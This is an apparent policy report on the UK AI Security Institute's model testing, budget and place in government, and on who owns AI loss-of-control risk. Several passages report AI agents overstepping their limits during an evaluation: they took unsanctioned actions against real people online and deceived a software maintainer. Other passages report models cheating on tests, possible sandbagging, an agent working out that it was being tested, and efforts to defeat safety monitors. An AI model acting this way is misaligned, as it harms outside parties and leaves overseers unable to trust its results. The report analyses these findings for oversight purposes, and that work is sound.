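The AI Security Institute now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office, which puts it nearer to the Prime Minister than it was in the technology department. One of its two directors, Henry de Zoete, advised Sunak on AI. In September 2026 the government made Leung vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The taskforce is a new unit at the centre of government, separate from Hogarth's. Its head is Ollie Ilott, AISI's first director, according to Civil Service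 World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

The Associated Press puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's. That implies a budget of about $80 million (roughly £60 million) for AISI. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the October 2026 Budget included an additional £120 million, which would cover about two years at that rate.

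AISI had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Normal civil service salaries would not have attracted many of them, so it tops up basic pay with a technical allowance. Its job adverts that year offered most recruits a total of £65,000 to £145,000. That is high for a civil servant but low for a frontier AI researcher, who can earn several times as much at an AI company. AISI therefore has to rely on people who care about the work or who want to examine models that few outsiders see.

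### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. No law obliged Anthropic to provide the model, since AISI gets access to models under voluntary agreements. A minister later told the Lords, according to proceedings reproduced by Westminster Brief, that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have Mythos and a related model, Fable, before their release.

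AISI's testers often want a version of the model with some of its safety filters switched off, because a determined criminal may find a way round the filters and the testers need to know what the model could do then. They give it the tools an attacker would have, set it a task and limit the computing power it can use. They repeat the task many times, because a model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Afterwards they go through the record of each run to see how the model reached its answer.

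Mythos faced two kinds of cyber test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to break into a deliberately weak system and find a hidden piece of text. In an attack simulation, it has to work its way through a whole mock network, where each step depends on the one before. Mythos did better than earlier models on the challenges and much better on the simulations.

AISI shares the results with the developer but does not certify any model as safe. The developer can then repair faults, delay or restrict the release, or go ahead regardless. Narayan told MPs in March 2026 that AISI also works with the national security community. It publishes some findings without the details that would help an attacker.

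Ministers can act on what they learn but cannot use it to stop a release. In this case they warned the public. On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, that a new generation of models could do work that had previously required rare expertise. Anthropic had already made the most consequential safety decision itself by choosing to restrict Mythos to selected partners.

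### What the models can do

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from about 10% in early 2024 to 50%. Success rates in tests of self-replication, or whether a model can copy itself onto other computers, had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The self-replication tests used simplified tasks in controlled settings. AISI judged that models were still unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

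For some kinds of malicious request, experts at the AI Security Institute needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards, but more than seven hours to get past those of a model released six months later. The institute still reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, so better safeguards may deter an amateur but not a patient professional.

In March 2026 AISI published results for seven models on two simulated networks. The larger one imitated a company's computer systems and took 32 steps to get through, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 14 hours. With equal computing allowances, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run, with a larger allowance, completed 22 steps. A few weeks later Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of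 its ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete the simulation.

The mock company had no security staff watching for intruders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that these models can attack a small, badly defended network once they are inside it, but not that they could overcome a bank's defences. On the other network, which imitated industrial controls, the best of the seven models averaged fewer than two steps out of seven. Still, no model had come close to finishing the company network in March, and two had done so by the end of spring, so a government's defence plans based on the March results would have been out of date within weeks.

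The same tests showed that a model's score depends on how much computing power the testers allow. When AISI allowed ten times as much, performance improved by up to 59%, and AISI found no point at which adding more stopped helping. An attacker with more money than AISI could therefore get better performance from the same model.

### The agents that went beyond the exercise

Between 25 and 28 July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a routine cyber evaluation 122 times with agents based on several models. The testers gave the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations on the live internet. The technical report, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, records 19 such actions. All of them failed, and AISI knows of no resulting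 harm.

Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the agents had tried to interfere with a real software project and deceive its maintainer. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes most of this to an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a couple of actions to one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI said it had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

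Its security team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had started on 25 July and staff noticed the unusual data transfers only on the 28th. Mengesha and colleagues first asked who would notice a runaway model. In this case, specialists whose job was to watch for dangerous behaviour may have taken up to three days to notice.

AISI suggested five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards, the deliberate internet access and the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents must not do online, according to Out-Law, a law firm's news service. These conditions make the incident weaker evidence for a future AI takeover. The agents were pursuing the task the testers had given them, and nobody has found signs that they had any other goal. But a human security tester would not need a written rule against deceiving strangers, and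 businesses that use AI agents will also give them vague instructions and internet access, though usually with safeguards on.

AISI followed up the incident with simulated tests. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, took unauthorised actions in these tests more often than OpenAI's earlier, less capable models.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November 2026, De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that AI could outpace human oversight, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. They gave two reasons. The first was that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, which has brought recursive self-improvement closer. The second was that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as The Straits Times quotes the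 letter.

AISI can support the second claim largely from its own work. It has found weaknesses in every model's safeguards. In July 2026 it reported on attempts to defeat the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally, and described unsolved problems. Its agents had also gone beyond a test its own experts had designed. The directors cautioned that a lack of evidence that safety techniques will work on stronger models does not show that the techniques will fail.

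The first claim relies more on evidence from the companies. Anthropic itself measured how much of its research Claude leads, and used its own models to make the ratings. AISI's cyber tests show fast progress on tasks that outsiders can set and mark, but designing a better AI model is a different kind of work. The directors are therefore right to be uncertain, especially about the timing. If AI takes longer to improve itself than they expect, the safeguards will still have limitations, but there will be more time to fix them.

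The Chancellor had announced an extra £120 million for AISI a month before the directors wrote. That timing counts against the possible explanation that they described a large danger because the institute's budget depends on one.

Burnham adopted their conclusion almost word for word. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, went slightly further in December. She described recursive self-improvement as imminent, according to *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026), a report in the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet. She wanted independent evaluators to have access to new models before release and said that Britain should work with China on the risk, although China is also a security threat. Stuart Harvey, a software executive, told ITPro that Britain should stop depending on the companies' permission and make transparency a condition of operating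 in the country.

The Associated Press contrasted Burnham's warning with President Trump's rejection of international guardrails. It also reported that, on the day Burnham spoke, Amodei announced a six-week delay to the next stage of Anthropic's latest model to strengthen its safety. No public evidence shows that the letter caused the delay.

### What a test can miss

A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it, but a failure is weaker evidence because the testers may have missed something. Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. AISI saw unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs in July, or about 8.2%. If every run had the same chance of it, a team that ran the test n times would miss it with probability (1 − 0.082)ⁿ. That is about 43% for ten runs, and the team would need about 35 runs to reduce it to 5%. The July runs used several models, so the true rate varied between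 them, but the calculation shows how easily a small test could have missed the behaviour.

Models can also mislead testers. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds an unintended shortcut will look more skilful than it is unless someone checks its method. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is more worrying because it could hide a dangerous ability. By December 2025 AISI had found that some models could sandbag when told to, but it had never caught one doing so during a real test. It had methods for detecting sandbagging but warned that these might work less well on stronger models, as techUK notes.

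Sandbagging would be most dangerous in a model that can detect when it is being tested, and models are getting better at this. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed-off test environment and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. It did not use this knowledge to fake its results, but a more capable system could use it to behave well only until the testing ended.

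### Access by permission

Until September 2026 AISI had tested every major Anthropic model before release. That month showed how quickly voluntary access can end.

| Release in 2026 | Model | AISI's access before release |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Tested |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Withheld |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | Tested |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly held back until US officials had tested them |

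ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic gave the model to American evaluators but not to AISI, and did not explain why. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which recounts a *Financial Times* story, says some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this, though nobody confirmed it. Washington had already intervened in June, when it temporarily barred foreigners from using Mythos and Fable after someone found a way round their safeguards. Minval Politika also reports that in August the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of what would happen if Britain lost access to the latest models.

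The American role became clearer later in September, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had asked the two companies not to share their new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, because the companies were American. The White House asked only for a delay, but if AISI finishes its tests after a model is released, the results can't help the developer fix the model before the public uses it. AISI can always test the public version, but that has the filters on, and some models, including Mythos 5.1, have no public version.

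The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about Mythos 5.1 in the Commons. Burnham agreed that AI was a risk to national security and praised Narayan's contribution in Cabinet, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before. The government could have offered little else, since it could not make Anthropic hand over Mythos 5.1. AISI also cannot demand documents or a company's own test results. Asked in a July 2025 parliamentary question whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister, Clark, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025).

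AISI also depends on the companies for recruits. Few researchers have worked with frontier models anywhere else, so AISI would have struggled to design its tests without them. But these recruits may share their former employers' assumptions or hope to return, and some people who led the government's early work on AI now work at AI companies. Nobody has shown that this has softened AISI's findings, and its publications fairly often embarrass Anthropic and OpenAI.

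AISI can test open-weight models, which anyone can download, without permission, but their developers cannot recall them if it finds a fault. In summer 2026 AISI found that the leading open models were as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Even if every American company cooperated fully, an early warning about a closed model would give defenders only a few months before similar abilities became freely available.

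### What cooperation has gained

The voluntary arrangement has achieved more than its critics expected. By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, several before release. At the time it rarely published results or said whether a company had acted on them, and PulseHub questioned whether AISI could hold such rich companies to account. AISI has since published much more, including findings about named models within weeks of their release.

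Some companies have also changed their products. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports and that it had made fixes in response to some. Letting AISI attack the monitors inside frontier companies goes further, because it exposes defences that customers never see. Companies may be more willing to allow this because AISI cannot fine them for what it finds. An inspector with legal powers might get little more than the documents the law specified, at least from a company whose lawyers advised it to volunteer nothing.

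That is a good reason to keep some informal cooperation, but not to rely on it entirely. A company has the most to lose from an outside test when its model is dangerous, and the present arrangement lets it refuse. In September 2026 AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that Anthropic promoted as its most advanced for biology and cyber security. Legal powers would not have solved the whole problem, because Anthropic would still have had to consider what the US government wanted.

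### How far the knowledge travels

AISI's findings reach the security agencies quickly. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use AI, with the Home Office on crime and with the defence ministry's scientists on weapons. Ministers wrote to business leaders about Mythos in the same month that AISI tested it. Ilott and Leung, who understand the tests, now work close to the Prime Minister in the AI Taskforce.

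This knowledge has spread more slowly through the rest of government. In April 2025 AISI published its self-replication test, designed to give early warning of systems that might escape control. The government's Chronic Risks Analysis, published three months later, did not mention loss of control. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, ministers have told the Lords that AISI's findings will inform existing regulators. But to use those findings, an energy or financial regulator needs staff who can work out what a result on a simulated company network means for a power station or a payment system. AISI has hired many of the people in government who could do that.

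Parliament has also had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer his committee's request for a meeting and had then offered a date during the parliamentary recess. AISI had spent part of that summer dealing with its own security incident, but the MPs needed its evidence to finish their inquiry into AI and the workforce.

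## Who owns the risk, and what would keep it owned

It is hard to say who in government is responsible for preventing the danger AISI studies from becoming a disaster. Several ministers and officials share the work, and most have held their posts for less than six months.

### How a risk gets an owner

The lead government department for a risk must score it and make sure that plans exist to prevent it, respond to it and recover from it. The health department, for example, leads on pandemics because its staff understand hospitals and vaccines. It must keep its plan up to date even in quiet years, and its ministers answer to Parliament if they neglect it.

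The model works best when one department controls most of what matters, and no department has that control over AI. Suppose AI agents escaped from an American company's test environment and disabled hospital computers in England. Health officials would look after the patients and the Home Office would treat the break-in as a crime. The business department would know the company's managers, AISI's scientists would know the AI model, and diplomats might have to ask Washington for help. Each could reasonably see the failure as mainly somebody else's. Responsibility for prevention is even harder to assign, because the department that deals most with AI companies also wants their investment.

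AI also does not get an owner in the usual way, because it is not in the NSRA. The technology department acted as owner until July 2026 because it ran AI policy.

In 2024, Hallett's Covid-19 inquiry recommended abolishing the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole system of government and making the Cabinet Office lead preparations for them. The government kept lead departments but gave the Cabinet Office a larger role. A serious loss of control over AI would probably affect the whole system of government.

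### Who is responsible in December 2026

| Person or body | Responsibility | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister | Chairs the AI Cabinet Committee and the National Security Council | Has little time for any one subject |
| Minister for AI | Leads AI policy and the AI Taskforce | Is not a secretary of state |
| AI Taskforce | Directs AI strategy and spreads the use of AI in public services | Must promote AI as well as manage its risks |
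| AISI | Tests models and advises ministers | Cannot give orders to companies |
| Business and science department | Deals with industry and funds research | Wants AI companies to invest |
| National Security Adviser and staff | Coordinate security policy across departments | Do not run the departments |
| Security minister, Home Office | Covers terrorism, hostile states and cyber crime | Deals mainly with human attackers |

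The taskforce is the closest thing this system has to a centre. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the taskforce's chair, the former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance, reports directly to Burnham. The taskforce reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, who as Cabinet Secretary is the country's most senior civil servant. It sits alongside Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce* reports that this office combines Downing Street, the main functions of the Cabinet Office and No.10 North, an outpost Burnham set up in Manchester. Only Burnham outranks everyone with a claim to direct the taskforce, so a serious disagreement among them would go to him.

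The July remit of Burnham's taskforce was to transform public services and bring growth, not to prevent catastrophe. The government compared it to the taskforce that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The announcement mentioned AISI only to say that it would move to the same office. Leung's appointment as security adviser in September gave the taskforce a stronger advocate for safety, but her colleagues are still responsible for getting more of the public sector to use AI.

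The AI Cabinet Committee could correct the balance, since its decisions bind every department. 10 Downing Street described its purpose on 30 November as "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". The announcement named no member except Burnham and gave no terms of reference. A committee made up mostly of economic ministers would hear more about data centres than about containment, while the Home Secretary and Foreign Secretary would bring advice from the intelligence agencies. Burnham also has to decide where the committee's work stops. The National Security Council already deals with threats to the country and had a sub-committee on resilience in March, so any of the three bodies could reasonably be given responsibility for a runaway model.

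After the 2023 white paper, the technology department set up a Central AI Risk Function, a team that monitored AI risks across the economy and kept the register that Jarvis mentioned in his answer on loss of control. AISI studied the models, while this team was supposed to work out what the dangers meant for other departments. Neither the July announcement about the taskforce nor Downing Street's in November mentions the team or its register. The staff may well be doing the same work under another name, but other departments cannot tell from either announcement who now keeps the register.

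### A committee asks for names

Before Burnham reorganised the government, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a group of MPs and peers, tried to find out who was responsible for what. *The National Security Strategy* (2026), its report on Russia and critical infrastructure as well as AI, found that, apart from the security minister's role, it was unclear which departments had to deliver which parts of the government's strategy. The committee thought this made outside scrutiny difficult.

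The technology department had strengthened that impression in January by declining to send a minister to the committee's last hearing, arguing that each department should lead on the science and technology within its own area of national security. Kendall later agreed to appear, but she and the committee could not find a date before the report came out. Her department's argument makes sense for drones, which the defence ministry buys and understands, but less sense for a general-purpose model that nobody can control, because no other department's area covers such a model until it does some harm.

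The committee wanted the government to publish a list of named ministers, each responsible for particular commitments, and to check their progress at fixed points. It also complained that it had not been able to question the National Security Adviser in public, as its predecessors had in every previous parliament. MPs on the Commons Defence Committee had earlier suggested a separate minister for homeland security, but the minister then in charge of the Cabinet Office saw no need for one because his department already coordinated the others.

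The government said in its reply, which the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy published on 24 June 2026, that it had assigned a lead department and assisting departments to each objective. These departments report on progress from time to time and have to correct any shortcomings. The government offered the committee updates, some in private, but did not publish the list of departments and wanted to choose which ministers appeared.

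This may be a good internal system, but outsiders cannot tell, and an owner whose name is secret feels less pressure than one whom MPs can call to account. The list also went out of date 26 days after the reply appeared, when Burnham dissolved the technology department.

### What a change of Prime Minister does to a slow risk

| Before 20 July 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|
| Liz Kendall represented technology in Cabinet as a secretary of state | Burnham removed her, and nobody holds the same post |
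| Kanishka Narayan was a junior minister for AI | He kept the subject and now attends Cabinet |
| AISI belonged to the technology department | It moved to the centre of government |
| The technology department handled online harms | The culture department took them over |
| The Central AI Risk Function kept an AI risk register | The main announcements do not mention it |
| The National Risk Register classed AI as a chronic risk | The classification stayed the same |

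The people and the scientific work survived the reorganisation best. Narayan had been AI minister since September 2025, The Straits Times notes, and that December he answered a parliamentary question about systems that might evade human control. When he joined the Cabinet, he called the risks "real" and the case for AI "compelling beyond our dreams", according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. AISI kept testing throughout. Its agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July, the day after the government confirmed that it was moving the institute. Nobody has suggested that the reorganisation contributed to the incident, but it may have been unclear that week which minister to contact.

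The change of minister and department disrupted Parliament's questioning more. The transcript of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) records that Kendall and her most senior official, Emran Mian, gave evidence on 8 July. A week later the committee sent them follow-up questions on topics from mobile phone theft to the closure of the 2G network, according to a summary of its *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State for Science and Technology* (2026). Five days after that, Kendall had lost her job and her department no longer existed. A successor can answer the letter, but is unlikely to feel bound by anything Kendall promised in person.

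Reorganisation also takes up officials' time. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimated in 2019 that creating a department costs about £15 million, with up to £34 million more in lost productivity while staff adjust. The technology department lasted less than three and a half years, so it had only recently settled down when Burnham broke it up. There was still a good case for the change, because AI affects every department and AISI's warnings now reach the Prime Minister more directly than they did in July.

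Even helpful reorganisations become a problem when they keep happening. Britain has changed Prime Minister four times since the government promised in its 2021 strategy to take AGI seriously. If each new Prime Minister had an 80% chance of keeping a given programme, it would have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of surviving all four changes. The 80% is invented, and a programme with visible results would do better than one without, which puts prevention at a disadvantage.

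Several proposals and existing bodies try to protect long-term work from this. They differ mainly in how far they rely on ministers' goodwill.

### A Chief Risk Officer and three lines of defence

In 2021 Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, proposed that government copy a system used in banks, which has three layers known as lines of defence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience promoted the same idea.

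Departments form the first line, where a named owner manages each serious risk from day to day. For loss of control over AI, the owner might be a senior official under Narayan with a written plan and a budget.

The second line is a Government Chief Risk Officer with a small central staff. The officer sets standards for departments, challenges assessments that seem too optimistic and looks for risks that no department covers. In July 2026, a Chief Risk Officer would have had to ask, before the technology department closed, where the AI risk register would go.

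Independent auditors make up the third line. They check whether the risk owners and the Chief Risk Officer are doing their jobs, and manage no risks themselves. They might test whether the official with the AI plan could reach the right person at an AI company in the middle of the night.

These arrangements need not cost much. Suppose 20 departments each had two extra risk staff, the Chief Risk Officer had 50 and the auditors had 30. At £100,000 a person, including pensions and offices, the 120 staff would cost £12 million a year. That is about a fifth of AISI's estimated annual budget, and the staff would cover every national risk, including pandemics and floods as well as AI. The staff numbers are assumptions, but even twice as many would be cheap by government standards. Carrying out their recommendations could be far more expensive.

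Banks are a mixed precedent. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated the industry after the 2008 financial crisis, concluded in 2013 that the three lines had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibility had become blurred and that risk staff lacked the status to challenge colleagues who were bringing in money. A Chief Risk Officer who warned against an AI company's plans while the business department was seeking its investment would be in much the same position. The officer would need direct access to the Prime Minister, and probably the right to publish a disagreement.

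Arbuthnot's Lords committee, which criticised the government's risk scoring in 2021, wanted the Chief Risk Officer to run an Office for Preparedness and Resilience that would set standards for departments and independently examine their preparations. In December 2022 ministers announced a weaker alternative, a Head of Resilience within the Cabinet Office who coordinates the work and reports to the ministers responsible for any failures. Hallett revived the idea in 2024, recommending an independent body, set up by law, to advise on preparedness and assess it. The government has been setting up expert panels instead, which ministers can more easily ignore or disband.

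Arbuthnot now sits on the joint committee that could not work out who was responsible for national security policy. His proposed office would have made that easier to establish, because it would have needed someone to audit, but it would not have produced a minister who wanted the responsibility.

### What the climate law changed

The Climate Change Committee is the best British example of a body keeping a slow risk on the agenda through several changes of government. Parliament created it in the Climate Change Act 2008. The Act commits the country to a long-term target for greenhouse gas emissions and requires ministers to set five-year limits, called carbon budgets, about twelve years in advance. The committee's experts recommend each limit, and ministers have to explain why if they set a different one. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government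 has to reply.

The clearest evidence that this changed a decision comes from 2011. The committee had recommended a limit for 2023 to 2027 that would roughly halve emissions from their 1990 level. The Treasury and the business department resisted it because of the cost to industry. David Cameron's government accepted it but conceded a 2014 review to the opponents. The Act allows ministers to change a limit only if circumstances have changed significantly. The committee advised that they had not, and the limit stayed. Without the Act, a Chancellor who disliked the limit could have waited for a better moment to drop it.

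The committee also shaped the target itself. In May 2019 it advised that Britain could cut its net emissions to zero by 2050 at a cost similar to the one Parliament had accepted for a weaker target in 2008. Parliament adopted the new target the next month. The committee was only partly responsible, since Theresa May wanted the target as a legacy and campaigners were pressing for it, but its costing helped to answer the Treasury's objections. Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan at the London School of Economics found that politicians from different parties used the committee's analysis in parliamentary debates.

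Courts have enforced parts of the Act too. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net zero strategy was unlawful because ministers had approved it without enough information on how its policies would meet the carbon budgets. Ministers had to produce another plan, which campaigners successfully challenged in 2024.

The committee has had much less success with individual policies and with preparing the country for a hotter climate. In September 2023 Sunak went against its advice and postponed the ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035, though Labour later restored the earlier date. The legal target stayed the same throughout, which is roughly what the Act's designers could have hoped for. But Parliament can still remove the target, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act.

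An AI committee could copy the independent advice and the duty to reply. If ministers had to answer each major AISI warning in Parliament within, say, a month, a new Prime Minister could reject the advice but not ignore it. Copying the carbon budget would be much harder, because researchers have no agreed unit for loss of control as they do for carbon dioxide, and a limit on computing power could become obsolete as models grow more efficient. The twelve-year timetable would also have to be shorter. A committee that reported on AI once a year would have missed the jump in cyber skills between March and May 2026.

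### The Welsh commissioner

Wales has tried to protect future people more generally. The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires Welsh ministers, councils and other public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who serves for seven years, longer than a term of the Welsh parliament. The commissioner can advise public bodies, investigate how they make decisions and publish recommendations. A body has to follow these recommendations unless it has a good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot block a decision or fine anyone.

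Supporters usually cite the Welsh government's plan for a relief motorway around Newport, at a cost of more than £1 billion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued that the road would fail future generations, but the inspector who led the public inquiry recommended building it. In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the plan, citing the cost and giving more weight than the inspector had to the environmental damage.

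Howe's intervention probably made the refusal easier to defend, but a change of leader is another good explanation for it. Drakeford had replaced Carwyn Jones, who favoured the road, only six months earlier. The law's best-known success may therefore owe a lot to who was in office, even though the law was meant to make policy depend less on that.

Other evidence points to modest effects. In *So, what's different?* (2020), the Auditor General for Wales found that public bodies supported the Act's principles and could show changes in how they worked, but needed to apply the principles more thoroughly. Individuals could also do little with the Act in court. In 2019 a judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure, describing the Act as deliberately vague and aspirational.

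The lesson for AI is that a broad duty to think about the future helps officials argue for action they already want to take. In Wales, such a duty did less to force officials who did not want to act. The climate law had more effect on reluctant ministers because it set a numerical target and a deadline, and a court could check whether they had met them.

### Who asks the questions

Until a law of that kind exists, select committees do much to hold ministers to their responsibilities. Each committee normally scrutinises one department. When Burnham broke up the technology department, Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee lost the department it scrutinised. Byrne's committee now covers the new business department, a committee on public administration mainly covers AISI's new home, and the joint committee covers national security. With several committees involved, ministers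 will probably face more questions, but each committee sees only part of the subject.

Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough, what the Hugging Face break-in meant for Britain's AI safety framework, whether companies had to report such incidents, and how confident the government was in developers' own testing before release. Her other questions were about Matt Clifford, the chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. He had just taken a job with Anthropic.

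A different minister replied on 18 September, the deadline she had set. McDonald (2026), the science minister, answered the questions about Clifford because his department oversees ARIA, and left those on AI safety for Narayan to answer separately. Narayan's noncommittal letter to Byrne followed five days later. By then two committees had asked whether the rules were adequate, and neither had received a commitment to change them.

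Committees cannot order ministers to appear or to change policy. They rely on publicity, which got results much faster in Clifford's case than on AI safety. He decided to resign two days after Onwurah wrote, though newspapers were also pursuing the story. An individual can settle a conflict of interest by leaving a post, but a minister who admitted that voluntary safety commitments had failed would have to find something to replace them.

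### Sunak, Clifford and Anthropic

Anthropic hired two of the people who had done most to shape British AI policy. Rishi Sunak became a paid senior adviser in October 2025, fifteen months after he left Downing Street. In its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs agreed with the Cabinet Office that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector, and noted that he had been the driving force behind the Bletchley summit.

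The committee advised Sunak not to use confidential information from his time in office, and not to lobby the government for Anthropic until two years after he left. He said he would give his pay to charity. The two years ended in July 2026, the month Burnham took over and began choosing people to run AI policy. The committee had no power to punish a breach, and it published its advice in the same month that the government abolished it. Ministers' ethics adviser now handles such cases.

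Clifford's case was more awkward because he intended to keep his public post. He chaired ARIA, whose projects include Safeguarded AI, a search for mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely. He had also helped Sunak organise the summit and written Starmer's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Onwurah and Byrne described his new job as a global lobbying role. Anthropic announced the appointment on 2 September, the day after it released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, though there is no evidence that the two were connected.

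According to McDonald, officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, eleven days after their merged department was created. In August they agreed that he could stay at ARIA if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not pass on information that would help it. The department's interim head approved the arrangement, which became public only when the job did. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. Stan (2026) remarked in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the safeguards had lasted five days.

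McDonald let him stay on as chair until 6 November, under stricter terms, while the department looked for a successor. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every two weeks on how the safeguards were working. If officials thought these measures necessary for his last two months, it is hard to see why they had accepted weaker ones when he planned to stay.

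Onwurah said that questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Byrne sent six questions in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), including whether the department would publish its assessment of the conflict and whether the government would review the rules on moving between senior policy posts and technology companies. He also complained that nobody in the department had told his committee directly that Clifford had resigned.

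What happened at ARIA is instructive because Parliament had deliberately protected the agency from political interference. The 2022 law that created ARIA prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years, a protection AISI lacks. Parliament also exempted ARIA from freedom of information requests. These protections help a research body outlast a government, but they leave outsiders fewer ways to find out whether a company has gained too much influence over it.

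No public evidence shows that Sunak or Clifford favoured Anthropic while in office. The safeguards could not establish whether they did, because they apply only after somebody has accepted a job. An official who hopes to work for an AI company may go easy on it years earlier, perhaps without realising it. A longer ban on officials joining AI companies would address this more directly, but it would also make recruitment harder for AISI, which hires from the same companies.

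## What the law lets the government do to AI developers

No British law requires a company to tell ministers that it is about to train a dangerous AI model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Many laws bind AI developers, but Parliament wrote them to protect privacy, children, patients or essential services. They affect a dangerous model only if its developer breaks one of them.

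### What binds a developer today

Ministers prefer to regulate AI at the point of use, by supervising the hospital or bank that uses a model instead of the laboratory that built it. In an April 2026 answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), Narayan wrote that this was right for "the vast majority of AI systems". At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The medicines regulator, for example, can keep an unsafe diagnostic tool out of hospitals, but it has no authority over the general-purpose model inside the tool.

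Data protection law applies more directly to AI development, because developers train models on text that contains personal information. The Information Commissioner's Office can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover and order it to stop using data unlawfully. Italy's data regulator used similar powers to block ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. But a company that obtained all its data lawfully could train a model to design pathogens without breaking these rules.

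Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom polices search engines and services where users share content. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also gave ministers powers to bring unregulated chatbots under that Act, a minister told MPs in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes these as powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly against illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used them by mid-October.

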